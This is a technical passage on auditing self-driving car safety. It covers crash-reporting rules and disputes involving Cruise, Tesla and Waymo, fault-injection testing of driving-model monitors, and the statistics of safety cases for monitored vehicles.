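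Companies must report allegations as well as confirmed facts, and update a five-day report when they receive important new information. But they do not have to look for further details, according to NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. If a passenger sees a doctor and tells nobody, the injury can stay out of the figures.

Nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone, because companies don't have to submit their mileage or fleet size. NHTSA also warns that the same crash can appear more than once, and that a company whose cars send back little data may report fewer crashes because it hears of fewer. This is a particular problem for driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars. Consumer Reports' *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the amended order for no longer requiring reports of crashes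 involving these systems when the only reason to report is that the car needed towing.

A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The US government also plans a rule on measuring the performance of automated vehicles. According to its regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget website, NHTSA will identify metrics to predict and track safety outcomes.

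### False reports, late corrections and redactions

A false report, a late correction and a lawful redaction can all leave the same gap in the published figures. To tell them apart, an assessor needs to know what the company knew when it filed the report.

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, admitted to submitting a false report about a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over, because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

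California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. That November, in an agreement with the US Department of Justice, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise accepted the conclusions of a law firm it had hired. The firm blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement, but found no proof that employees had meant to mislead officials in meetings the day after the crash, where connection problems disrupted the video they tried to show.

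The car's cameras had accurately recorded the dragging, but the written report was false because it left the dragging out. A tamper-evident log would not have prevented this, though an auditor who compared the report with the video would have found the omission.

CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* counts 14 crashes between the robotaxi service's launch in June 2025 and January 2026, two of them with minor injuries. According to Electrek, Tesla first classified a July 2025 crash as property damage only, then changed it in December to a minor injury with hospitalisation. The federal order requires such updates, and people sometimes report injuries late, so the change alone isn't evidence of deception. But anyone who calculated an injury rate before December would have missed one of the few injuries in the data.

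Severity can be uncertain even when a company reports a crash promptly. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a Tesla that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph in September 2026. One passenger claimed to have sought medical care, and the report to NHTSA lists a minor injury with hospitalisation. In an injury rate based on such reports, this claim counts the same as a confirmed hospital stay.

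The federal order allows companies to ask NHTSA to redact three items as confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written description of the crash. Tesla asked for redactions, saying its reports contained confidential business information.

Redacting crash descriptions can make a driving model look worse than it is, as well as better. Tesla's descriptions became public in May 2026, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that remote operators were driving in at least two of the crashes. One drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Without the descriptions, an analyst could have blamed the driving model for both.

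### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

Another dispute concerned whether Tesla still had the data from a crash. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a stop sign and a red light in Florida at about 62 mph while its driver reached for his phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that a jury in August 2025 found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

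The *Washington Post* reported that month that the car had uploaded its crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find the data, but located it on its servers after an expert for the plaintiffs found evidence of the upload on the car's computer. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence. Tesla replied that it had handled the data clumsily but had not hidden it on purpose. The verdict concerned defects in Autopilot and misleading claims about its safety, so it does not prove that Tesla falsified or deliberately withheld crash data.

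The case is now before a federal appeals court. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. The plaintiffs argue that the jury had enough evidence (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Tesla was still urging the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash.

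### Whether Waymo's school-bus remedy worked

A fleet can also have a dangerous fault that does not appear in its crash rate. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users, and as a result some classified themselves as blocking the school bus and moved on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic tickets but no collisions, so the fault would not have appeared in a crash rate. A hash check would also have missed it, because the cars were running the approved software.

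Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case on 22 September 2025, and its engineers identified the cause in October. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. The company said at the time that the updates had meaningfully improved performance, according to Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025).

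The incidents continued, and the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, is examining cases involving school buses in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA as finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025.

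That finding alone does not show how well the remedy worked, because the period after it was much longer. The installation ended 56 days after the first known case, and the query started 354 days after that. If incidents had continued at the same rate, about 86% of them would have come after the remedy. If the remedy had cut the rate by five-sixths, about 51% would have, which is still a majority. The calculation assumes that the fleet's mileage, the school calendar and people's willingness to report incidents stayed the same, which is unlikely.

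Bot Mutiny reports that the total number of incidents is hidden in the public version, so outsiders cannot calculate the incident rate before and after. But even a large drop in that rate would leave a serious fault if cars still pass buses while children are crossing. NHTSA will therefore also look for the causes of the later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is relevant evidence, but a car receives a citation only if someone records the violation and the authorities pursue it. Schools also close for part of that period, when fewer school buses run. Waymo could give stronger evidence by reporting how often its cars met a stopped school bus, how often they passed one illegally,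 and how it found those cases. The probe has reached no conclusion, and nobody has shown that Waymo falsified its figures.

### Data recorders and rules outside the United States

Many cars have an event data recorder, which saves measurements such as speed and braking around a crash. NHTSA amended its rule for these recorders in December 2024, extending the required record before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raising the sampling rate from 2 to 10 times per second. The longer record can show the approach to a crash, but the rule does not require the recorder to save whether a person or the software was driving.

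UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a data storage system that records when the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. It must hold at least 2,500 entries, which should cover about six months of use. Since it stores events and times instead of video, it can help establish whether the person or the system was driving, but it cannot show why the driving model failed to brake.

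The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to report serious safety problems within a month and vehicle performance every year. A UN text on automated driving systems, which a working party approved in January 2026, also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government demand safety information from the companies responsible for self-driving vehicles, and creates independent inspectors to investigate incidents. A company commits an offence if it provides false safety information or withholds relevant information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, and much of the detail on records and reports depends on further regulations.

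### Checking the figures against other records

All these rules rely heavily on what manufacturers record and disclose, so an auditor needs evidence from elsewhere.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent logs, such as bus or roadside cameras | Violations and crashes that the company did not report | Events out of view of a camera |
| Insurance claims | Injuries and damage that other people reported | Crashes without a claim, and recent injuries |
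| Police reports | Crashes that an outsider recorded | Many minor crashes, and whether the software was driving |
| On-board and server copies | Lost uploads, altered records and wrong mileage | Events that the car never recorded |

The school-bus case shows how useful independent records are. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, according to The Straits Times, and Atlanta's public schools recorded another six. Waymo counted only 12 citations in its recall report, although these figures may cover different dates and types of event.

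An advantage of insurance claims is that an injured person has a reason to file one, whatever the company's log contains. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo published a comparison covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had two bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance. The 95% upper limit for two claims is about 7, which is so far below 26 that roughly 70% of Waymo's claims would have to be missing before the comparison became inconclusive. However, Waymo took part in the study, and injury claims can take months or years to arrive.

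The most direct check of the company's records is to compare the recordings in the cars with the copies on the server. Gaps in the recordings' numbering reveal missing uploads. The auditor can also add up the cars' odometer readings, subtract the miles that people drove, and compare the result with the published total. In the Benavides case, evidence on the car's computer of an upload led to the missing server copy. An auditor should inspect a random sample of cars directly, because a list that the company prepares from its server will omit whatever the server has lost.

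An auditor can use police reports to estimate how many crashes are missing from the company's records. Suppose the auditor finds 50 police reports of crashes involving the fleet's cars, and the company has a record of 46. The best estimate is that the company records 92% of crashes. Correcting for the missing crashes raises the upper limit in the earlier example from 0.30 to 0.33, still below the benchmark of 0.35. But with only 50 reports, the true share could be as low as 81%, which would raise the limit to 0.37. At the same match rate, the auditor would need about 150 reports to rule out a limit above the benchmark.

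The auditor also needs to examine each of the four missing crashes. If one of them injured someone, the company's count of zero is wrong, and the limit is at least 0.47. Nor can the auditor assume that the company records injury crashes as reliably as minor ones, or crashes unknown to the police as reliably as those the police know about.

Outside researchers will find this matching difficult, because the public NHTSA data give only the month of a crash and omit the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. An official auditor would need the full dates and identification numbers. The auditor should also collect the police reports before asking for the company's records, so that the company cannot choose which crashes to compare.

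## Testing the checks with deliberately corrupted data

Police reports can reveal crashes that a company failed to record, but no outside record shows how many corrupted models a monitor missed. Real corruption is also rare, so a fleet may drive for years without producing enough cases to judge the checks. Engineers therefore use fault injection, in which they corrupt a system on purpose and record what happens and whether the monitors raise an alarm.

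### From simulation to a closed track

A test plan should cover every point where corruption can enter, because a check that catches one kind may miss another.

| Entry point | Corruption to inject | Check that should respond | Harm to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Lidar distances 10% too long | Comparison with the car's own speed | Gap to the vehicle ahead |
| Stored weights | Two flipped bits | Repeated hash, activation ranges | Collisions and lane departures |
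| Computation | A wrong value in one layer's output | Layer sums, known-input test | Error in the planned path |
| Command | A brake command that arrives late | Time limit in the brake unit | Extra stopping distance |
| Outgoing report | A smooth but false slowdown | Comparison with roadside sensors | Delay to other traffic |
| Stored record | A trip filed under the wrong software version | Provenance record | False records that reach a training set |
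| Returning update | An outdated model with a valid signature | Version counter | Cars that install it |

Engineers start in closed-loop simulation, where a crash can't injure anyone. To test the last three rows, they also need working copies of the traffic server and the fleet database.

Engineers should run each scenario without a fault, with the fault but no monitor, and with both the fault and the monitor. The fault-free runs matter because some of them may also end in a crash, which an engineer could otherwise blame on the injected fault. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested the driver-assistance software OpenPilot in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. Of the 120 fault-free drives, 12 ended in an accident, 10 of them in the scenario where the vehicle ahead braked to a sudden stop.

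The next stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the driving software runs on a real vehicle computer while a simulator supplies the sensor data and carries out the commands. This exposes delays and computing faults that a pure simulation can miss. On the test bench that *FaultGene* describes, a simulated car that lost 10% of its camera frames completed 94% of its car-following runs and 89% of its sharp turns, but only 55% of its overtaking manoeuvres. Testing only car-following would have greatly understated the effect of the lost frames. Bit flips did the most damage in the control software, whose output goes directly to the actuators.

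Some injected faults never take effect, for instance because the software does not use the altered value during the run. *FaultGene* treats such runs as invalid, along with runs in which the traffic gets stuck. Counting these runs as misses would underrate the monitor.

Closed-track testing comes last, because it uses real tyres, brakes and sensors but allows far fewer runs. Its main use is to check the simulation. If a car stops within 19 metres in the simulator but needs 25 on the track, the simulated outcomes are too optimistic. The track should include slippery surfaces. In one set of simulations by Chen and colleagues, the protections prevented 47% of accidents from steering faults on a dry road, but only 18% when the road had a quarter of its normal grip.

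### What happens after the alarm

For each run, engineers should record when the corruption started, when it first changed the car's output, when the alarm came, when the fallback took over and when any hazard occurred. Suppose a bit flip at 10 seconds affects only the detection of cyclists, the first cyclist appears at 40 seconds and the alarm comes at 40.3 seconds. The detection delay is 30.3 seconds, but the alarm comes only 0.3 seconds after the flip first changes the car's output.

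A test that counts only alarms can record a success even when the vehicle crashes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated drive in which animals crossed the road and a monitor based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety correctly requested braking. The software that chose between plans gave the normal plan a higher score, so the vehicle kept driving and braked too late to prevent collisions.

The fallback can also cause accidents. Chen and colleagues corrupted OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead in 120 simulated drives, all of which ended in an accident when nothing intervened. Automatic emergency braking prevented every accident when it had its own sensor, but only 19% when it used the corrupted distance. The researchers also tried a learned controller that took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. Even with fault-free sensor data, it reduced forward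 collisions from 82.5% of drives to 1.7% but increased lane departures and side collisions from 17.5% to 65.8%.

Protections that work alone can interfere with each other. When Chen and colleagues corrupted both distance and steering, a simulated driver prevented 69% of accidents. Adding emergency braking and limits on the software's commands lowered the figure to 50–52%. They attribute the drop to the emergency brakes overriding the driver. But the driver and command limits prevented only 38% without emergency braking, so the limits may be the larger problem. Engineers need to test each protection both alone and in combination.

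A test report should give the change in total accidents as well as the detection rate. Suppose engineers inject 100 faults, and 40 of them cause an accident when the monitor is off. With the monitor on, it raises an alarm in 38 of those 40 cases, and the fallback prevents 30 of the accidents. In the other 60 cases, needless stops cause 2 new accidents. The monitor detects 95% of the dangerous faults and prevents 75% of the original accidents, but because of the new ones, the total falls by only 70%, from 40 to 12.

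A car that stopped whenever it was in doubt could score well on all of these measures without ever finishing a trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which injects faults into high-level commands in simulation, also examines how often its monitor rejects valid commands and whether the vehicle completes its mission.

### Why random faults find so little

Fault injection is older than self-driving cars. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) traces it to tests in which researchers disturbed the pins of computer chips or exposed chips to radiation. Later tools, such as AVFI and Kayotee, simulated sensor failures in self-driving cars and disturbed the inputs to the cars' neural networks.

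Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, showed how inefficient random testing can be, using driving systems from NVIDIA and the Chinese company Baidu. In several weeks, 5,000 random injections produced no safety hazard. About 2% of the single-bit faults led to wrong commands, but the systems recovered every time. The researchers then used a tool called DriveFI to select faults and moments likely to be dangerous. In less than four hours it found 561 candidates, of which 460 caused hazards.

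These 460 faults belonged to only 68 of the 7,200 scenes tested, so a fault at a random moment would rarely occur in a scene where it could do harm. Most temporary errors also disappear when the computer calculates the next command a fraction of a second later.

A flipped bit in a model's weights lasts longer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues studied such faults by flipping two bits at a time and running OpenPilot in CARLA, a driving simulator. The main experiment combined four traffic scenarios with five types of fault and repeated each combination 20 times, for a total of 400 simulations of up to a minute each. In the table, a forward-collision hazard means the car came too close to the vehicle ahead.

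| Fault | Forward-collision hazard | Lane-departure hazard | Mean time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | – |
| Random bits, random moment | 0.5% | 1% | 13.91 s |
| Bits selected for their effect, random moment | 31% | 68% | 6.50 s |
| Bits selected for their effect, dangerous moment | 42.25% | 76% | 3.64 s |

Random faults caused little more harm than no fault. When both the bits and the timing of the fault were selected, 24.5% of the runs ended in a forward collision and 61% in a side collision. Some runs produced both kinds of hazard, so the two percentages overlap.

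The researchers behind the high figures looked for the worst bit flips, so those figures don't show how common dangerous flips are. Many flips could be dangerous despite the low figures, because a production system has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, according to earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite. If 400 random pairs cause no collision, up to 0.75% of all pairs, or about 400 million, could still be dangerous by the rule of three.

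The results from Zhao and colleagues show how quickly a monitor has to respond. They do not measure coverage, because the study did not test a monitor and left protection during driving to future work. Hazards occurred after 3.64 seconds on average, too soon for a hash every five seconds to be reliable. Faults that steered the car to the right caused a hazard after 1.32 seconds on average. A hash every second can take 1.25 seconds to find the change, which leaves almost no time to correct the steering.

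The main experiment used OpenPilot 0.8.9, an old version. A smaller test covered two scenarios on version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned model. Selected faults still caused forward-collision hazards in 35% of runs and lane-departure hazards in 50%, so the newer version has the weakness too. Both versions are driver-assistance systems, and a robotaxi with independent sensors and checks might do better.

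Engineers need random faults to help estimate how often an accidental error does harm, and selected faults to supply enough dangerous cases to test a monitor.

### False perceptions at a junction

Nascimento and colleagues inject the results of a fault instead of the fault itself. They define a hallucination as a false perception that the control software treats as real, such as a car that does not exist. Their framework alters the list of surrounding vehicles just before the control software receives it. Engineers can therefore use the same test on cars with different sensors and networks, and study a failure before they know its cause.

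The researchers ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with hallucinations switched on. Five other cars approached from the left and had right of way. The table compares the odds of a collision in runs with hallucinations with the odds in normal runs.

| Hallucination | What the control software receives | Odds of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One real car is absent | 5.20 times |
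| Blind region | All cars in part of the view are absent | 4.92 times |
| Angular drift | Cars appear in the wrong direction | 2.52 times |
| Phantom | A car appears that does not exist | 2.23 times |
| Latency | Information arrives late | 1.81 times |
| Linear drift | Cars appear at the wrong distance | 1.46 times, not statistically significant |

Overall, hallucinations multiplied the odds by 3.09. The published figures imply that collisions rose from about 1% of runs to about 4%.

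The ranking depends heavily on the junction. Rotating the car's view 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by seven, but no rotation to the left made a significant difference. Collisions became less likely when the hallucination involved the third approaching car. Severity also matters. A delay of about 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, so a test that used only the shorter delay would have missed the danger.

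The study also shows why engineers should log whether each fault occurred. In half of the test conditions, a single random draw at the start of each run decided, with a probability between 1% and 50%, whether a hallucination would last for the whole run. On average, about 18% of these runs should have contained one. Yet the smallest distance to another car averaged 1.73 metres less than in normal runs. If the unaffected 82% matched the normal runs, the distance in the affected runs would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres, which is more than the normal distance of 8.62 metres, so something else probably differed between the two groups.

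The collision results look more reliable because the odds stayed close to normal when the probability was 1% or 5%. Engineers can avoid this problem by also loading the injection software in the normal runs, with the fault switched off. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report the number of faults that took effect.

### How many trials are enough

If a monitor detects a share p of dangerous faults, the chance that it detects all of n independent ones is

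pⁿ

A monitor that detects 99% of injected faults has less than a 5% chance of detecting 299 out of 299. Detecting all 299 therefore supports a claim of at least 99% detection at 95% confidence. The same claim needs 473 trials if the monitor misses one fault, and 628 if it misses two. The engineers should fix the number of trials in advance, because testing until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

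On the hardware bench, *FaultGene* assumes 12 minutes per run, so 299 runs take about 60 hours. But to support a claim about dangerous faults, engineers need 299 faults that would have caused a hazard. If 0.5% of faults are dangerous, as with the forward-collision hazards from random bit flips, they need almost 60,000 runs, or about 500 days on one bench. If 42.25% are, they need about 710 runs, or six days.

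Repeating one test many times does not give independent trials. Chen and colleagues ran 12 combinations of scenario and starting distance ten times each, and the emergency brakes with their own sensor prevented all 120 accidents. With 120 independent trials, that result would support a claim that the brakes prevent at least 97.5% of such accidents. If the repeats were nearly identical, the evidence is closer to 12 trials, which support only 78%.

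The result also applies only to the kinds of corruption in the sample. A monitor that catches 299 bit flips may miss every lidar error. If engineers divide 299 trials equally among the seven entry points, each gets about 43, which supports a detection rate of only 93%. Running 299 trials for each entry point takes 2,093 runs, or more than 17 days. Even then, random trials don't show how the monitor would perform against an attacker who searches for a fault it misses.

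### Corruptions reserved for the final test

Engineers cannot judge a monitor by its results on the corruptions they used to tune it. Suppose they try 20 versions of a monitor on the same 30 corruptions, and each version really detects 90% of such corruptions. Each version has about a 4% chance of catching all 30 by luck. If the versions' results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 58%. The engineers would probably choose that version and report 100% detection, although it is no better than the others.

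Engineers need a separate set of faults for the final test, preferably held by another team. *FaultGene* tuned its test-generation software on 600 combinations of scenario and fault and kept 200 others for evaluation. For a monitor, the reserved set should also include whole kinds of corruption that the engineers did not use in tuning. Otherwise the test shows only that the monitor handles new examples of familiar faults. If the engineers change the monitor because of a result, the reserved set becomes tuning data and they need a new one.

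A monitor that learns only from normal operation avoids part of this problem. Sateesan and Dushku set TERMon's alarm ranges using an uncorrupted model, so the ranges could not have been fitted to the test faults.

### Keeping the test from causing harm

A fault test deliberately produces the false commands, reports and records that the checks are meant to stop. The test needs to be physically or technically separate from live systems, and its data needs labels that identify it if it reaches those systems anyway.

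| Hazard | Separation | Label or check |
|---|---|---|
| A test recording enters the fleet database | Separate storage and upload accounts | A test mark inside the signed record |
| A false report reaches a live traffic server | A copy of the server, and test certificates that live servers reject | A test identity in every message |
| An injected fault stays active | Injection software that production cars do not contain | Hash checks and a fault-free drive before release |
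| A test crash or test mileage enters the safety figures | A separate register of test vehicles | A run number on every log |
| Staff mistake a real fault for part of the test | An automatic stop for any alarm outside the planned period | A log of each planned start and end |

Labeling corrupted recordings as test data is not enough to keep them out of the fleet database, because the labels can be lost. Suppose a test car with lidar distances 10% too long produces 50 recordings, and a conversion program copies the distances but drops the test label. If the database accepts everything without a test label, it will store these recordings as normal driving. The database should accept only recordings signed by a production car, and test cars should have different keys. After the test, engineers can search the fleet database for the test's run numbers and for copies of its recordings.

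Radio messages need separate precautions, because a passing car can receive a false hazard warning directly from the test track. Engineers can replace the antenna with a cable to the test receiver or run the test in a shielded building. If they have to transmit in the open, they should use test certificates and a site beyond radio range of public roads.

Restarting a car removes a bit flip from working memory, but not an altered file in storage or a false calibration. Before the car leaves the test site, engineers should restore the approved files, compare their hashes and repeat a fault-free drive. During the test, each injected fault should end automatically after a set time or when the car loses contact with the test controller. Production software should not contain the injection tool, because an intruder could use it.

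A safety driver alone does not provide enough protection on the track. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a driver who reacted in one second could avoid 77.5% of the accidents caused by steering faults, but a driver who took 3.5 seconds could avoid only 40%. If a fault turns the front wheels 2 degrees at 50 km/h, the car moves about 7.5 metres sideways in 2.5 seconds, the standard reaction time in the simulations. The track needs at least that much free space beside the lane, plus room for the driver to correct the car's path. The car also needs an emergency stop that works without the computer under test.

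Nascimento and colleagues consider fault injection in real traffic too risky. On public roads, engineers can instead corrupt a second copy of the driving model that is disconnected from the actuators, traffic servers and live fleet database. The approved model keeps driving while the monitor checks the corrupted copy. This test can measure detection and false alarms in real traffic, but it can't show whether the fallback would have prevented a crash.

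## Making the safety case for a monitored vehicle

Fault-injection tests give a manufacturer an estimate of its monitor's coverage. Driving on roads and in simulation gives it an estimate of how often the model fails dangerously, meaning that the car would crash if nothing intervened. A simple formula combines the two:

accident rate = rate of dangerous model failures × (1 − coverage)

If the model fails dangerously once in a million kilometres and the monitor prevents 99% of the resulting crashes, the car should crash once in 100 million kilometres. This calculation is appealing because it greatly reduces the testing needed. By the rule of three, supporting that crash rate directly would take 300 million kilometres without a crash. Supporting the failure rate and the monitor's effectiveness separately takes 3 million kilometres without a dangerous failure, plus 299 dangerous faults that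 the monitor handles successfully every time.

### What the formula assumes

The formula is nearly true by definition for one version of the model on one set of roads, since coverage is the share of would-be crashes that the monitor prevents. It becomes unreliable when the coverage figure comes from a different version, different roads or a different mix of faults. It also assumes that the monitor always works and never causes a crash itself.

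A monitor's coverage depends on the mix of failures the driving model makes. A monitor might prevent 95% of collisions with stopped cars but only 20% of collisions with crossing cyclists. If 80 of the model's 100 dangerous failures involve stopped cars and 20 involve cyclists, the monitor prevents 80 crashes and 20 still happen. Engineers then retrain the model, and its failures with stopped cars drop from 80 to 20 while its failures with cyclists stay at 20. The monitor now prevents 23 of 40 crashes, so its coverage has fallen from 80% to 57.5% even though the monitor hasn't changed. Engineers who still relied on the 80% figure would expect 8 crashes instead of 17.

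That is still fewer than 20. But if the retrained model also fails with five more cyclists, the total rises to 21 crashes. The car is then slightly less safe than it was with the old model, even though the new model has fewer than half as many dangerous failures.

### An experiment with five stages of training

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in the CARLA simulator. They trained an end-to-end driving model and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor stayed the same throughout. It had no learned components and used a lidar that the driving model did not. It tracked objects from one scan to the next and triggered emergency braking when the car was going too fast for its distance from something ahead.

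Each version of the model drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. It first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed each drive with the monitor on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the same danger.

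The table compares the second and fifth stages of training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, model alone | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |
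| Average | 0.60 → 0.42 | 75% → 58% | 0.154 → 0.174 |

On average, the model alone crashed 31% less often after the extra training, but the monitored car crashed 13% more often. Engineers who had kept using the coverage figure from the second stage would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the real rate.

Removing failures can lower a monitor's coverage, but it cannot by itself raise the number of crashes. The extra training must therefore have added failures that the monitor could not handle, like the extra cyclists in the example. This may be because a better model drives farther before it crashes and so meets situations that the earlier version seldom reached.

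Terrosi and colleagues simulated an immature car because a mature one would crash too rarely to measure. Even the fifth version crashed about every 2.4 kilometres without the monitor. The researchers do not apply their numbers to real vehicles or claim that the effect is common. Their tables give no margins of error, and the 4% rise in normal traffic could be chance. But the experiment does prove that the effect can occur, so a safety case cannot assume that it won't.

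When a monitor is very good, the formula's result is more sensitive to small changes in coverage. If coverage is 99% and a new model halves the number of dangerous failures, a drop in coverage to 98% cancels the whole gain.

### What to test again after an update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the model and the monitor together whenever the learned part changes, and admit that this takes much more work than assessing them separately. A UN working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs similarly treats a retrained system as a new version that needs fresh validation, verification and assessment before a controlled update under Regulation 156.

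| What changes | Tests to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model | Reserved faults with the existing monitor, activation ranges, closed-loop drives | The new model may fail in different ways |
| Monitor or its threshold | Reserved faults, false alarms per hour, fallback tests | Misses and needless stops both change |
| Training data | All tests of the retrained model, and of the monitor if it learned from the same data | One bad batch can affect both |
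| Fallback | Closed-loop and track tests for each type of alarm | The same alarm may no longer prevent the crash |
| Sensors or computer | Calibration, detection delays, false alarms per hour | Normal readings and timing shift |
| Roads or weather | Model failures, coverage and false alarms in the new conditions | The old figures describe other conditions |

Engineers should run the old and new models through the same scenarios, as in the experiment, and compare how many crashes the monitor fails to prevent with each model. Comparing coverage alone can mislead in either direction. In the cyclist example, the first retraining lowered coverage but made the car safer.

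Releasing an update to a few cars first is sensible but gives weak statistical evidence. If 50 cars drive 300 kilometres a day for two weeks without a crash, the manufacturer has 210,000 kilometres of data, which supports a claim of at most one crash per 70,000 kilometres. A trial of this size would reveal a gross error, but not a doubling of a rare kind of crash.

Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training a model on its monitor's alarms would reduce coverage further. It probably would, because training on alarm-based uploads lowered coverage in the same way in the earlier example.

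### Common causes

A common-cause fault is a single fault that defeats two protections at once. For a monitored vehicle, the most important one is corrupted training data shared by the driving model and its monitor.

A wrong calibration file made the lidars in some cars measure distances 10% too long. A driving model trained on their recordings learns the wrong distances, and a monitor trained on the same recordings accepts them as normal. If the release test also uses recordings from those cars, the model will pass despite the error. The safety case then appears to contain three independent pieces of evidence, although all three depend on the same calibration file.

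Even rare common-cause failures can add more to the accident rate than everything else in the formula. Suppose a monitor prevents 99% of crashes from ordinary failures and none from failures that it shares with the model. If shared failures make up 1% of the total, true coverage is 98%, and the accident rate is twice what the formula predicts. If they make up 10%, the rate is 11 times the prediction. A test with randomly injected faults will not reveal this problem, because those faults are unrelated to the training data.

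Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list erroneous training data as one reason a model can be unreliable even in the conditions it was meant for. They recommend generating separate datasets for training and verification and having independent testers verify the model. Separate datasets do not help much, however, if the same miscalibrated cars collected both or the same program labelled both.

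Engineers can search for common causes of failure by listing everything the model and the monitor each depend on and comparing the two lists. The two may share a camera, power supply, clock, map, software library or labelling contractor. For a more direct test, engineers can corrupt a batch of recordings in copies of the training sets, train both the model and the monitor on the corrupted data, and see whether the monitor catches the model's new errors.

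The monitor in the 2022 experiment had its own lidar and was not trained on the model's data, yet its coverage fell. Independence removes common causes of failure, but changes to the model can still produce harder cases for the monitor.

### When the monitor does harm or stops working

In the 2022 experiment, the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. Terrosi and colleagues point out that in road tests of some autonomous vehicles, other drivers often hit the car from behind after it braked hard. They add that a model might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely, but that prompt the monitor to brake. A fuller formula includes this harm, as well as the time during which the monitor is broken:

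accident rate = f · (1 − c · w) + s · k

Here f is the rate of dangerous model failures, c the coverage while the monitor works, w the share of time it works, s the rate of needless stops and k the share of those stops that end in a crash.

A vehicle might have 10 dangerous failures per million kilometres, 99% coverage and a monitor that works 99% of the time. The first part of the formula then gives 0.20 crashes per million kilometres. At an average of 25 km/h, one needless stop every 256 hours is 156 stops per million kilometres. If one stop in 1,000 ends in a crash, that adds 0.16. The total is 0.36, while the simple formula gives 0.10. Crashes from needless stops may be less severe than those the monitor prevents, so the manufacturer should also do the calculation for injury crashes alone.

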